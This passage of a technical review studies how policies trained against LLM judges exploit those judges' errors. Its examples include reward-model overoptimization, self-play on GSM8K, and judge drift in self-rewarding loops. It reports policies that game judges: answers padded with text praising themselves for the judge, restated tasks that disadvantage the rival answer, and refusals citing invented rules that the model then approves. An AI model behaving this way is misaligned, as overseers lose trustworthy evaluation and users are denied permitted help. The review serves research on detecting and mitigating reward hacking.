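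It is less clear whether more reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step first, and that models trained to reason at length picked them least often. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, reasoning had inconsistent effects and seemed to increase self-preference in Qwen models. The two findings are compatible if reasoning helps a judge detect mistakes in general but doesn't reduce its bias towards its own outputs.

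Yang and colleagues instead had judges choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices. This requires changing only the prompt, and it reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

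## How optimization exploits a judge's errors

The accuracy figures and biases described so far were measured on fixed sets of outputs. In a self-improvement loop, the agent changes its outputs in response to the judge's verdicts, so a judging mistake that is rare in a test can become common.

### Why a test misses the errors that matter

Suppose the summarizing model occasionally puts a wrong figure in a confident sentence, and the comparator always prefers summaries with this fault. If 2% of summaries have it, it appears in about 4% of randomly chosen pairs, so it can lower the comparator's measured accuracy by at most four points. But a program that writes 50 summaries and returns the comparator's favorite will return a faulty one 64% of the time, because there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 50 has the fault. With 200 summaries, the chance rises to 98%.

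Training has a similar effect. The formula behind DPO gives the best policy by multiplying each output's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the output's reward, and then rescaling. If the faulty summaries earn 0.5 more reward than the others and β is 0.1, their odds rise by a factor of about 148, which takes their share from 2% to 75%.

A judge's average accuracy weights each error by how often the original model triggers it, and optimization changes those frequencies. This can happen without any part of the loop representing the judge's weakness. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough.

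Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the resulting pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model in place of human judgment, trained other reward models on its preferences, and optimized policies against those. As optimization continued, the policies' scores from the trained models kept rising, while their scores from the first model rose and then fell. This over-optimization was less severe with larger reward models. In some later experiments with language-model judges, true quality never rose.

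### Self-play on grade-school mathematics

Zhou's GSM8K experiment is the clearest case. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged each one individually, without seeing the correct answer. DPO then trained the model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. This loop raised the judge's pass rate to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20, measured on 1,319 test questions and averaged over three runs.

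Zhou kept accuracy low by switching off Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode and having it reply with only a final answer and a trace of its working. The model solves about 93% of these problems when it can reason first, so the experiment shows what happens to a policy that is usually wrong, not how Qwen3-4B would normally do on this test.

A control run helps show that the inflation came from the reward and not from DPO itself. Zhou replaced the judge's verdicts with an exact match against the known answers and left the algorithm and data unchanged. The judge-truth gap then changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 0.03. On the same comparison, training on the judge's verdicts raised its pass rate by 0.14 and left accuracy flat.

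The number of wrong answers barely changed during training, but the judge accepted more of them. Zhou measured this with the original judge, so a change in the judge's weights can't explain the increase. The accepted wrong answers were neatly laid out but had mistakes in the arithmetic. They were also shorter than before, so a simple preference for longer answers can't explain the increase either.

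Exploitation didn't happen in every run when Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, using five random seeds. In three runs the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points with no change in accuracy, and in two it didn't rise. The outputs also grew longer in the three inflated runs, which didn't happen with Qwen. If a builder runs such a loop only once and finds no inflation, that may be luck.

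### How large the gap can grow

Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate, and m the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts a share 1 − m of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so its pass rate is

a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting the accuracy a gives the judge-truth gap:

gap = (1 − a)f − am

Before training, Zhou's policy had a = 0.209, and the judge had f = 0.651 and m = 0.036. The gap was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.51, which is more than two thirds of the final gap of 0.74. Training added the rest by raising f to about 0.9.

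Since f can't exceed 1 and m can't be negative, the gap can't exceed 1 − a. A policy that is right 20% of the time can have a gap of up to 0.80. When Zhou let the model reason, its accuracy was 0.84, so the gap could be at most 0.16, and it reached only 0.09. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model answered truthfully 89% of the time, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than it should have.

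As stated, this ceiling is arithmetic, since no judge can accept more than 100% of answers, so it can't be falsified, although Zhou says it can. It becomes a forecast when a builder calculates it using the judge's accuracy from before training, which assumes that training won't lower that accuracy.

The ceiling may help explain why some loops of this kind work. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a policy's score on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8% after 100 steps of training on a judge's verdicts, without known answers. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%, and training on random rewards gave 72.8%. A policy that is already right 72% of the time leaves a gap of at most 28 points. However, 100 steps may be too few to show whether accuracy would later have fallen, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

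### Other judges accept the same mistakes

A model that trains against itself might learn errors that only it would accept. Zhou tested this by giving the same policy's answers to other judges not used in the training. Each judge scored answers one at a time, and the table shows the share of wrong answers it accepted.

| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65% | 91% |
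| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three must accept | 44% | 55% |

The panel's 55% comes from the run in which it did best. Averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers.

Zhou attributes the panel's failure to a blind spot shared by all three model families, which respond to how plausible an answer looks. Their errors are correlated, but that explains only part of the failure. Three independent judges with the same error rates would still all accept a wrong answer about 48% of the time (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). The panel fails mostly because each judge accepts most wrong answers. Llama alone accepted 57%, and adding the other two judges lowered that by only two points.

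After a policy was trained with a reward for satisfying all three judges, the panel accepted 73% of its wrong answers, up from 41%, while its accuracy stayed the same. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't used in that training, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%, so the policy had learned something more general than the quirks of the three judges.

### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if uncertain had little effect. Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and to accept the candidate only if the two matched. Qwen3-4B's false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, although the candidate's answer was visible throughout. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell to 3.5%.

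This commit-first judging should work because a judge that reaches its answer independently accepts a wrong candidate only when it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. This bound is based on the same idea as Chen, Wei and colleagues' limit on judge accuracy. When the judge was only instructed to solve the problem, its false-positive rate was 71.9%, so the answer it was judging must have influenced its verdict.

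The 1.2% comes from only 128 questions and probably represents a single wrong answer. In a stricter version on the full test set, Zhou hid the candidate's answer until the judge had solved the problem. The judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

Independence alone may not explain the size of the improvement. The commit-first rule also leaves the judge no discretion, because a match between two answers settles the verdict. In the Gemma experiments, the ordinary judge had 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first had 2,048 tokens and its reasoning mode switched on. Some of the difference there could come from the extra reasoning.

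Commit-first judging also needs a judge that can solve the task. On programming problems, it cut the gap for Qwen3-8B from 0.38 to 0.23, but raised it for the weaker Qwen3-1.7B from 0.59 to 0.64, because that model's own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can check for a match. Two good summaries of a document rarely share a sentence, so the summarizer's comparator couldn't use the rule in this form.

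When both conditions hold, the judge's own solutions in effect serve as an answer key. Zhou trained the policy on whether its answers matched the judge's independent solutions. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over the whole experiment, so commit-first judging removed the false signal of progress, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat. It is also unclear why a builder would train a policy that solves 20% of the problems when a judge that solves 93% could simply replace it.

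### How far a stronger judge helps

Zhou's main experiment leaves open whether a model that writes out its solutions would exploit a judge in the same way. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, that wrote full solutions to GSM8K problems. They were trained against frozen judges that read one solution at a time and answered yes or no without reasoning. The experiment covered 12 combinations of eight judges and the two models.

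No combination raised accuracy on 200 held-out problems by more than 0.04, and Wang couldn't distinguish the gains from chance. The share of answers the judge accepted rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. The table covers the smaller policy, which started at 0.33 accuracy, and lists the judges by their AUC before training.

| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
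|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 0.09 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 0.11 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 0.33 |

Under the weakest judges, the policy lost the ability to solve arithmetic problems it could previously solve. With the small OLMo judge, acceptance of held-out answers reached 100% while accuracy fell to 2%, a gap of 98 percentage points. Zhou's ceiling on this gap, calculated from the starting accuracy, would have been 67 points.

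Policies fooled the stronger judges less deeply. Over the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between a judge's AUC and the depth of exploitation was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). But AUC is only a rough guide, since OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B differed by just 0.06 before training, and by the end one accepted 89% of wrong answers and the other 47%. Even the best judge in the table ended up accepting nearly half of the wrong answers.

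The wrong answers looked ordinary. Qwen2.5-7B accepted one in which the 1.5-billion-parameter policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Wang repeated the training with known answers as the reward to test whether the judges had caused the flat accuracy. The larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points on 500 held-out problems, so the judges were the reason it had not improved before. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it might not have improved within 150 steps under any reward. That would not explain its collapse under weak judges, because its accuracy stayed at about 0.32 when it trained with known answers.

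Tracking accuracy only on training samples would have misled a builder. Under the Qwen2.5-3B judge, the larger policy's randomly sampled answers to held-out problems had become 23 points more accurate by step 50, but its answers when it always chose the most likely next token had not detectably improved. The policy was producing its usual answer more consistently, which is the sharpening that Huang and colleagues describe. Training on known answers had the same early effect.

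Twelve combinations of judge and policy are too few to settle what controls the speed of exploitation. It may depend on how far the policy's ability exceeds the judge's, or mainly on the judge. Two comparisons that Wang chose in advance went against the first explanation, but the overall correlations couldn't distinguish it from the second. The combinations also share judges and policies, each had only two to four runs, and only one judge was smaller than its policy.

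In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a larger policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge of single solutions. The judge could solve 67% of the problems, and the policy started slightly below that but soon overtook it. The policy's validation accuracy peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for training on known answers, and then declined while the reward kept climbing. Training with the judge helped at first, but a builder without known answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

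Adding a critic helped. A second copy of the policy argued against each solution, and the judge read both sides before deciding. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held for much longer. This depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, so it had also learned to exploit the judge.

### Which errors a policy finds first

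A judge may have many weaknesses that no policy ever finds. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict the first one from two numbers that a builder can measure before training. A policy can only learn a trick that it sometimes produces and that the judge sometimes accepts. Their "exposure" score multiplies the two:

exposure = N × p × f

A trick earns about Npf rewards per training step, where N is the number of responses in the step, p is the share of them that use the trick, and f is the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 2% of them and passes 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that appears in 1% and passes 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The first should therefore spread sooner, although an audit that measured only how often the judge accepts each trick would rank the second as more dangerous.

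Lyu and colleagues tested this on 14 kinds of empty or evasive output that some judges mark as correct. Models exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs. In all 12, the first trick to spread had the highest exposure of the 14, but it had the highest false-positive rate in only six and was the most frequent in only two. The researchers also recorded predictions for ten further runs before training and identified the right trick in nine.

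The score predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, another trick with a higher false-positive rate later took over. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where GRPO gives a successful trick more weight because few other responses earn a reward. A rewarded response has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one in a group of eight, but about 0.5 if six are rewarded, as can happen on an easy problem where many responses are correct.

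These results need a large qualification because the researchers had first taught the policy all the tricks by including them in its fine-tuning data. The original model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and runs without this preparation showed no exploitation. The judges also scored answers one at a time and had the correct answer for comparison.

Plausible mistakes, by contrast, are common under a weak policy. Before self-play, 79% of the answers from Zhou's policy were wrong, and the judge accepted 65% of those, or about 130 rewarded mistakes in a batch of 256 answers. These are many different mistakes rather than one trick, so the formula doesn't strictly apply, but it may explain why Zhou and Wang found exploitation without planting anything.

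A policy can learn to exploit a judge's criteria even when it never trains on the judge's verdicts. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents. The reward measured how well an answer's wording satisfied simple versions of the criteria that judges use, such as faithfulness to the source. Some policies learned to copy the documents word for word. Their accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, averaged 0.21, compared with 0.51 for the untrained model, though a reference-free judge would rate the copied text as highly faithful.

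A penalty meant to stop policies from gaming the answer format instead raised the copying rate from 0.27 to 0.99. The automated judge returned no score for 28% to 41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, which made its average score harder to interpret. The summarizer could fail in the same way, because a summary that copies the document's opening paragraphs contains no false statements.

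### Exploitation with frozen weights

A loop that edits prompts or picks among outputs can exploit a judge without changing any weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues had one model both write and judge successive revisions. The judge's scores became inflated as the revisions went on, although only the text the model was working from changed.

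Simply selecting the output a judge rates highest is enough to exploit its errors. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems and then judge them. The judge accepted about 88% of its favorites, but only 29% passed hidden unit tests, a gap of 59 percentage points. For single attempts, 27% passed the tests and the gap was 20 points. Zhou did not suppress the model's reasoning here, so the experiment also addresses part of the objection to Zhou's main result.

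These results depended heavily on the judge's instructions. Llama-3.1-8B judged the same programs under a strict prompt and a lenient one. Under the strict prompt, it accepted fewer of the selected programs than passed the tests, for a gap of −0.11. Under the lenient prompt, it accepted more than passed, and the gap was 0.72.

Some builders try to limit exploitation by keeping the optimized system close to the original. Wahi's paper, which compares training, selection and prompt editing mathematically, cites a bound for choosing the best of n outputs. The KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is at most

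ln n − (n − 1)/n

For 16 candidates this is 1.84 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. In two of Wang's combinations, the policy had moved between 5 and 16 nats before exploitation became clear. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but Zhou's gap of 0.59 shows that a short distance does not guarantee safety. Wahi explains that an exploit may lie close to what the model already does, so a small shift can concentrate probability on it.

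A judge's errors harm selection only if they favor some outputs over others. If a judge's only error is to add the same bonus to every output, its scores are wrong but its ranking is correct, so picking the highest-scoring output does no harm, however many candidates there are.

A bad revision of one summary affects only that summary, but an instruction accepted into the summarizer's prompt affects every later one, as happened in the production system that Wahi described. One advantage of prompt editing is that people can read the instruction. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) examines this advantage by checking whether evolved system prompts spell out the exploit they rely on. Even a readable prompt can have effects that aren't obvious. For example, "Put the main finding first" is harmless unless the model starts inventing a main finding for documents that don't have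 one.

### Does comparing two answers avoid the problem?

Nearly all of these judges scored single answers, so the figures don't apply directly to comparators. Optimization should still exploit a comparator's errors, because this requires only that the errors favor some outputs and that the search keep the outputs the comparator prefers.

Comparators may do better than judges that score one answer at a time, because general leniency applies to both answers and cancels out. When one of the two answers is correct, seeing it might also stop the comparator from accepting the wrong one.

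That second advantage depends on how often a correct answer is present. If a policy is right 20% of the time and writes two independent answers, both are wrong in 64% of pairs, both are right in 4%, and exactly one is right in 32%. Even a comparator that always identifies the correct answer has to judge the other 68% of pairs by something else, such as which of two wrong answers is more convincing.

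The maximum gap also changes with a comparator. The natural equivalent of the pointwise gap is the child's win rate minus the share of pairs in which its output is truly better, counting ties as half. If parent and child are equally good, that share is 50%, so the win rate can overstate the child's success by up to 50 points, whether both agents are right 20% of the time or 99%. High accuracy limits the pointwise gap because it leaves few wrong answers to accept, but a loop that uses a comparator can still record repeated wins without improving. These false wins do less harm, though, if both outputs are correct.

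Kenton and colleagues replaced their pointwise judge with a comparator, hoping it would be harder to exploit. The comparator picked one of two solutions to the same problem, which earned a reward of 1, while the other earned 0. With the total number of judgments held equal, the policy exploited the comparator faster than it had exploited the pointwise judge. They concluded that comparison trained the policy more efficiently towards what the comparator rewarded, including qualities other than correctness. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and it had no separate validation set.

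Liu, Yu and colleagues ran the other direct test in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B to reproduce the pairwise preferences of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, on a broad mix of user requests. One version gave its verdict immediately and agreed with the larger model on 90% of pairs, while the other reasoned first and agreed on 95%. They then trained a Llama-3.1-8B policy against each version, using win rates as rewards.

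The policy trained against the first comparator did increasingly well when that comparator judged its answers but badly when gpt-oss-120b did, so 90% agreement on ordinary answers hadn't prevented severe exploitation. The policy trained against the reasoning comparator did well with both that comparator and gpt-oss-120b. It also scored 90.8% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers. OpenAI's much more capable o3 scored 92.4%.

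Liu, Yu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the policy had learned to manipulate the judges. It filled its answers with text addressed to the judge instead of the user, including praise for itself. It also restated the task with extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's real requirements and marked down the other answer for missing them. This works particularly well in a comparison because it makes the other answer look worse as well as making the policy's answer look better.

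An exploit learned against a pointwise judge can also fool a pairwise one. In the study, a policy trained against a pointwise reasoning judge learned to refuse requests by citing an invented rule and then to approve its own refusal. GPT-4.1, comparing pairs, still gave it 89.6% on creative writing. The study measured quality only with other models, but reading these answers was enough to show that the scores were wrong.

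Karlekar and colleagues' Duel-Evolve is the best counterevidence, since its accuracy in mathematics rose steeply even though its comparator judged which answer was more convincing. But its policy had frozen weights and was right 57% of the time at the start. At that accuracy, both answers are wrong in about 18% of independent pairs, compared with 64% for a policy that is right 20% of the time. These differences are consistent with Zhou's account, but no experiment has varied them one at a time with a comparator as the judge.

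Commit-first judging could extend to comparators on tasks where answers can be checked for a match. The comparator would first solve the problem itself, then prefer whichever candidate agreed with its solution, and declare a tie if both or neither did. The tie rule would stop it from rewarding the more persuasive of two wrong answers. For summaries, before reading either candidate, the comparator could list the facts and figures that a good summary needs. Zhou suggests committing to a rubric in this way for open-ended work but does not test the idea.

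## What happens when the comparator changes during the loop

Most of the judges described so far were frozen while a policy learned to exploit them. In many loops the comparator also changes, which can correct or compound its errors.

### Outputs, weights and criteria

A comparator can become less reliable without changing if the agent's outputs move away from the kind it judges reliably, which is called output drift. Suppose the summarizer's comparator is right 85% of the time on pairs of plain five-sentence summaries. Thirty rounds later, the summaries contain tables and lists of caveats, and the comparator might be right only 65% of the time on these.

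Preference drift is a change in what the comparator rewards. It can happen when one model both writes and judges, because training the model to write also changes the weights it judges with. In SERL, for example, the judge came to favour whichever answer it saw second.

A comparator's preferences can also drift when its written criterion changes, even if its weights stay the same. In the Adaptive Focus variant by Liu and colleagues, a model picks the rubric every ten rounds. It tended to move from accuracy towards the holistic rubric, which also counts clarity and formatting, though no schedule required this. One possible reason is that parents and children late in the loop often give the same final answer, so the comparator has little to judge except presentation.

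Adaptive Focus had the best record of the six variants even though its rubric changed during the runs. But the model could choose from only three rubrics, all of which included correctness, and the engine still picked parents by their scores on labelled examples. A loop that lets a model write its own criteria and has no labelled examples lacks both safeguards.

A builder can detect preference drift by saving a few hundred pairs from the first round and asking the comparator to judge them again later. If the verdicts change by more than the usual noise, the comparator's weights or rubric must have changed. The saved pairs contain only old outputs, so detecting output drift requires correct verdicts on current outputs.

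### When errors feed on themselves

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, separates a loop that settles from one that runs away. Let eₜ be the share of the comparator's verdicts that are wrong in round t, and suppose that

eₜ₊₁ = a × eₜ + c

The constant c is the error each round adds regardless of earlier mistakes, for instance because the outputs have drifted. The factor a measures how strongly existing errors carry over. Part of the old error disappears each round if a is below 1, but if a is above 1, training on wrong verdicts produces more wrong verdicts in the next round. The table starts from an error of 0.05 and sets c to 0.02.

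| Round | Error with a = 0.8 | Error with a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.068 | 0.116 |
| 3 | 0.074 | 0.159 |
| 8 | 0.092 | 0.545 |

With a = 0.8, the error levels off at c/(1 − a) = 0.10. With a = 1.2, it keeps growing until it nears the maximum possible error rate. The loop shows runaway divergence if the gap between the judge's verdicts and true quality grows this way.

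Both loops get worse at first, so a rising error doesn't prove a runaway. The size of the increases is more informative, because in this model each increase equals the previous one multiplied by a. The increases are 0.030, 0.036 and 0.043 when a = 1.2, but 0.010, 0.008 and 0.006 when a = 0.8. In practice, this pattern is hard to detect early on. Even with 1,000 labelled pairs per round, each estimate of the error would be uncertain by nearly a percentage point, which is more than the difference between 0.030 and 0.036.

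A comparator's error rate can level off and still be too high. With a = 0.8 and c = 0.1, it settles at 0.5, which is no better than guessing at random.

### Training the judge along with the writer

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a changing judge amplifies its own errors. They measured "self-reward fidelity", the share of the current policy's answers on which the model's verdict matches that of an oracle, GPT-5. Fidelity here therefore means agreement between two language models, not with the truth. In one check, replacing GPT-5 with a small safety model changed the final fidelity by at most 1.4 percentage points.

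The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and questions that test whether a model answers safely. In each round, the model wrote five answers per question and judged each one separately as safe or unsafe. The loop turned these pointwise verdicts into preference pairs and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. At the start, GPT-5 approved 89.9% of the answers and agreed with the model's verdicts 84.8% of the time. After three rounds, approval had risen to 92.2% and agreement to 91.1%.

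Zhu and colleagues then flipped some of the correct labels in the first round and left the labels in later rounds alone. In a control run, a frozen copy of the original model did the judging after the first update, while the writer continued to train. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of answers that GPT-5 approved. The first-update figures are derived from the reported totals.

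| Fidelity of the first round's labels | First update | Next two updates, judge changes with the writer | Next two updates, judge frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

The loop went from improving quality to reducing it as the initial fidelity fell from about 81% to 72%. At 76.3%, quality rose slightly in the first round and then fell 7.2 points over the next two, so a check after the first round would have missed the decline. Freezing the judge almost eliminated the loss. Bad labels did little direct damage in this range, and most of the decline came from letting them change the judge.

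Zhu and colleagues explain this by the weights that answering and judging share. An update that improves the answers also improves the judging if both tasks require the weights to move in similar directions. If wrong verdicts point the update against the direction that would improve the judging, the judging gets worse. They prove this for a single small update but don't prove that the damage must build up over many rounds.

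Two stress tests that altered only the training questions give some evidence of a runaway. Disagreement with GPT-5 started at 15% in both tests. It rose to 26% in one and 32% in the other after three rounds, and to 58% and 72% after six. In the simple model above, acceleration like this requires *a* to be about 1.4.

Training can also fail without tampering. Llama-3.2-3B started with 88.6% of its answers approved and a fidelity of 71.8%. After three rounds of ordinary training, GPT-5 approved only 45.4% of its answers. For this model, improvement stopped at around 75% to 77% fidelity, so a threshold measured on one model doesn't transfer exactly to another.

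Fidelity percentages also depend on how many answers are good. A judge that called every answer safe would have agreed with GPT-5 on 89.9% of the larger model's initial answers, more than the real judge did, but it would have given the loop no pairs to train on. Fidelity should therefore be read alongside the approval rate. After the smaller model collapsed, its fidelity was 44.4%, almost the same as the share of answers GPT-5 approved, as would happen if the judge accepted nearly everything.

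In the untampered run with the larger model, freezing the judge lowered final approval only slightly, to 91.5% instead of 92.2%. But the experiment lasted only three rounds, and policies have learned to exploit frozen judges over longer runs. Freezing therefore prevents failures caused by changes in the judge, but not exploitation by the policy.

### Using earlier and later versions as a check

Some methods let the judge change but limit how much each round depends on its latest judgments. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) compares the current model's ranking of its answers with the previous round's model's ranking of the same answers. If the two rankings disagree, the answers are probably close in quality, so training should not put much weight on the difference between them.

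CREAM expresses the agreement as a consistency rate C and trains on a mixture of two DPO losses:

C × (loss for the current verdict) + (1 − C) × (loss for the opposite verdict)

With C = 1, this is ordinary DPO, which always rewards the model for preferring the winner more strongly. With C = 0.8, the loss is lowest when the model's implied probability of preferring the winner is 80%, and with C = 0.5, it is lowest when the model has no preference. In the original version, each answer's reward is how much more likely the current model is to write it than the reference model is. Wang, He and colleagues used this instead of prompted verdicts because they found that small models follow judging instructions poorly.

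When Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B without tampering, its approval fell from 88.6% to 56.4% with CREAM and to 45.4% with plain self-rewarding. CREAM also ended higher than plain self-rewarding in all eight of their comparisons under stress.

Checking for consistency between neighbouring rounds can miss both shared bias and slow drift. If both versions of the comparator prefer longer summaries, they agree, and CREAM treats their biased verdicts as reliable. Small changes can also add up over many rounds. Suppose each version gives the same verdict as its predecessor on 95% of pairs, and the changes are independent. After ten rounds, the latest version would agree with the original on only 67% of pairs.

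Wang, He and colleagues also prove that the basic cycle of labelling and training converges. Because the labelling step chooses whichever verdicts best fit the current model, convergence means that the model and its labels stop changing, not that the labels are right. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues use consistency in training reward models that write out their judgments, and they too describe such self-training as often unstable and open to reward hacking.

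Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, address a different problem. As a self-rewarding model improves, its best and worst answers become more alike. In their experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, the difference in score between chosen and rejected answers, as measured by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold over four rounds. DPO changes the weights in the direction

gradient of ln π(chosen answer) − gradient of ln π(rejected answer)

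so when the two answers are nearly the same, the terms cancel and training stalls.

One method builds training pairs using answers from past and future versions of the model. The current model and the original model each write seven answers to a question, and the lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the rejected answer. The loop then trains a temporary "future" model on these pairs. That model writes seven more answers, and its best one replaces the chosen answer if it scores higher. The loop discards the future model and trains the current one on the updated pairs.

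Two rounds of this method take about as much computation as four ordinary rounds. With it, Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 29.44% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.69% with ordinary self-rewarding. A language model judges the responses on that benchmark, but the method also scored 2.66 points higher on TruthfulQA, which has known answers.

The current model still scores every answer one at a time, so the method doesn't protect the judge from drift. It may even remove a useful limit on updates. When all of a model's answers are equally good, updates should shrink, because the judge can reward only irrelevant differences. Pairing new answers with old ones keeps updates large even if the judge has started to reward something other than quality.

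*Co-rewarding* (2025) takes its training labels from a source that changes more slowly than the policy. In one variant, the policy trains towards answers from a teacher model, which the program updates gradually. Another variant uses agreement between answers to differently worded versions of the same question. Both variants suit reasoning problems, where a program can check whether answers match, but they don't suit summaries.

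The simple error model suggests that a slow teacher delays runaway error without removing its cause. If the teacher moves only a tenth of the way towards the new model each round, with a = 1.2 and c = 0.02, its error would take 28 rounds to reach the level that a fully updated judge reaches in three. The delay is useful if someone checks the loop in the meantime.

Zhu and colleagues instead limit how much training changes the judge. At the start of each round, their method finds the directions in which changing the weights would alter the model's verdicts on 16 saved answers. It then halves the part of each training update that lies along those directions. Llama-3.2-3B ended at 84.4% approval instead of 45.4%, though still below its starting point. The three stronger models lost only 0.2 to 0.3 points compared with normal training.

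The method uses no labels, so it can't distinguish good changes to the judge from bad ones. In an untampered run with Llama-3.1-8B, about 45% of what it removed would have improved the judge and 40% would have harmed it. Checking fidelity directly requires labels, but with only 256, the estimates typically varied by about one percentage point.

### Replacing the evaluator on purpose

A fixed evaluator limits what an agent can learn and gives it a stationary target to exploit. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) therefore lets evaluators evolve alongside the agents they judge. The name combines the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that species must keep adapting because their competitors do, with the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change would help.

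The search runs in epochs. Within an epoch, one frozen evaluator judges the work of all the agents, which keeps their scores comparable. Evaluators in this system accept, reject or grade one piece of work at a time. Meanwhile, the search produces challengers to the evaluator and tests them on examples with known labels, such as papers with recorded acceptance decisions. At the end of the epoch, the best challenger replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on those examples. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator and rescores old agents only when the search returns to them.

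The system compares evaluators using a cautious estimate of their accuracy. If an evaluator has been right S times and wrong F times, its score is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, a curve showing which accuracies are plausible given that record. An evaluator that was right on 90 of 100 examples scores about 0.84, while one that was right on 9 of 10 scores about 0.64. An evaluator is therefore unlikely to be selected because of a short lucky streak.

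The table compares the best agents with those from a search that kept its evaluator fixed.

| Task | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 75.0% | 82.1% | Tests on 28 held-out tasks |
| Polyglot, programming | 69.9% | 71.7% | Tests on 166 held-out tasks |
| Writing scientific papers | 21.8% | 40.5% | Acceptance by four automated reviewers |
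| Writing mathematical proofs | 3.73 out of 7 | 4.33 out of 7 | Average from three automated graders |

The coding results have the best external checks, but they show gains of only two tasks on DeepSWE and three on Polyglot. The evolving reviewer can't have contributed much as a filter on DeepSWE. The winning coder appeared after the third change of reviewer, and the first three replacement reviewers accepted 40 of the 41 failing patches they judged. Only the last reviewer in the run rejected most failing patches, and it also rejected most of the working ones. The gain more plausibly came from changes to parts shared by the coder and the reviewer, where work on one could improve the other. These made up 83% of the accepted code changes.

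The gain in paper writing is larger. One of the four reviewers came from the same evolving search, but the result without it is still 44% against 26%. The best writer used about five times as much search as the baseline, though another writer reached 38.8% with nearly the same amount as the baseline. No human experts judged the papers. For proofs, leaving out the search's own grader lowers the score to 4.03, slightly below the 4.08 of a hand-designed prover.

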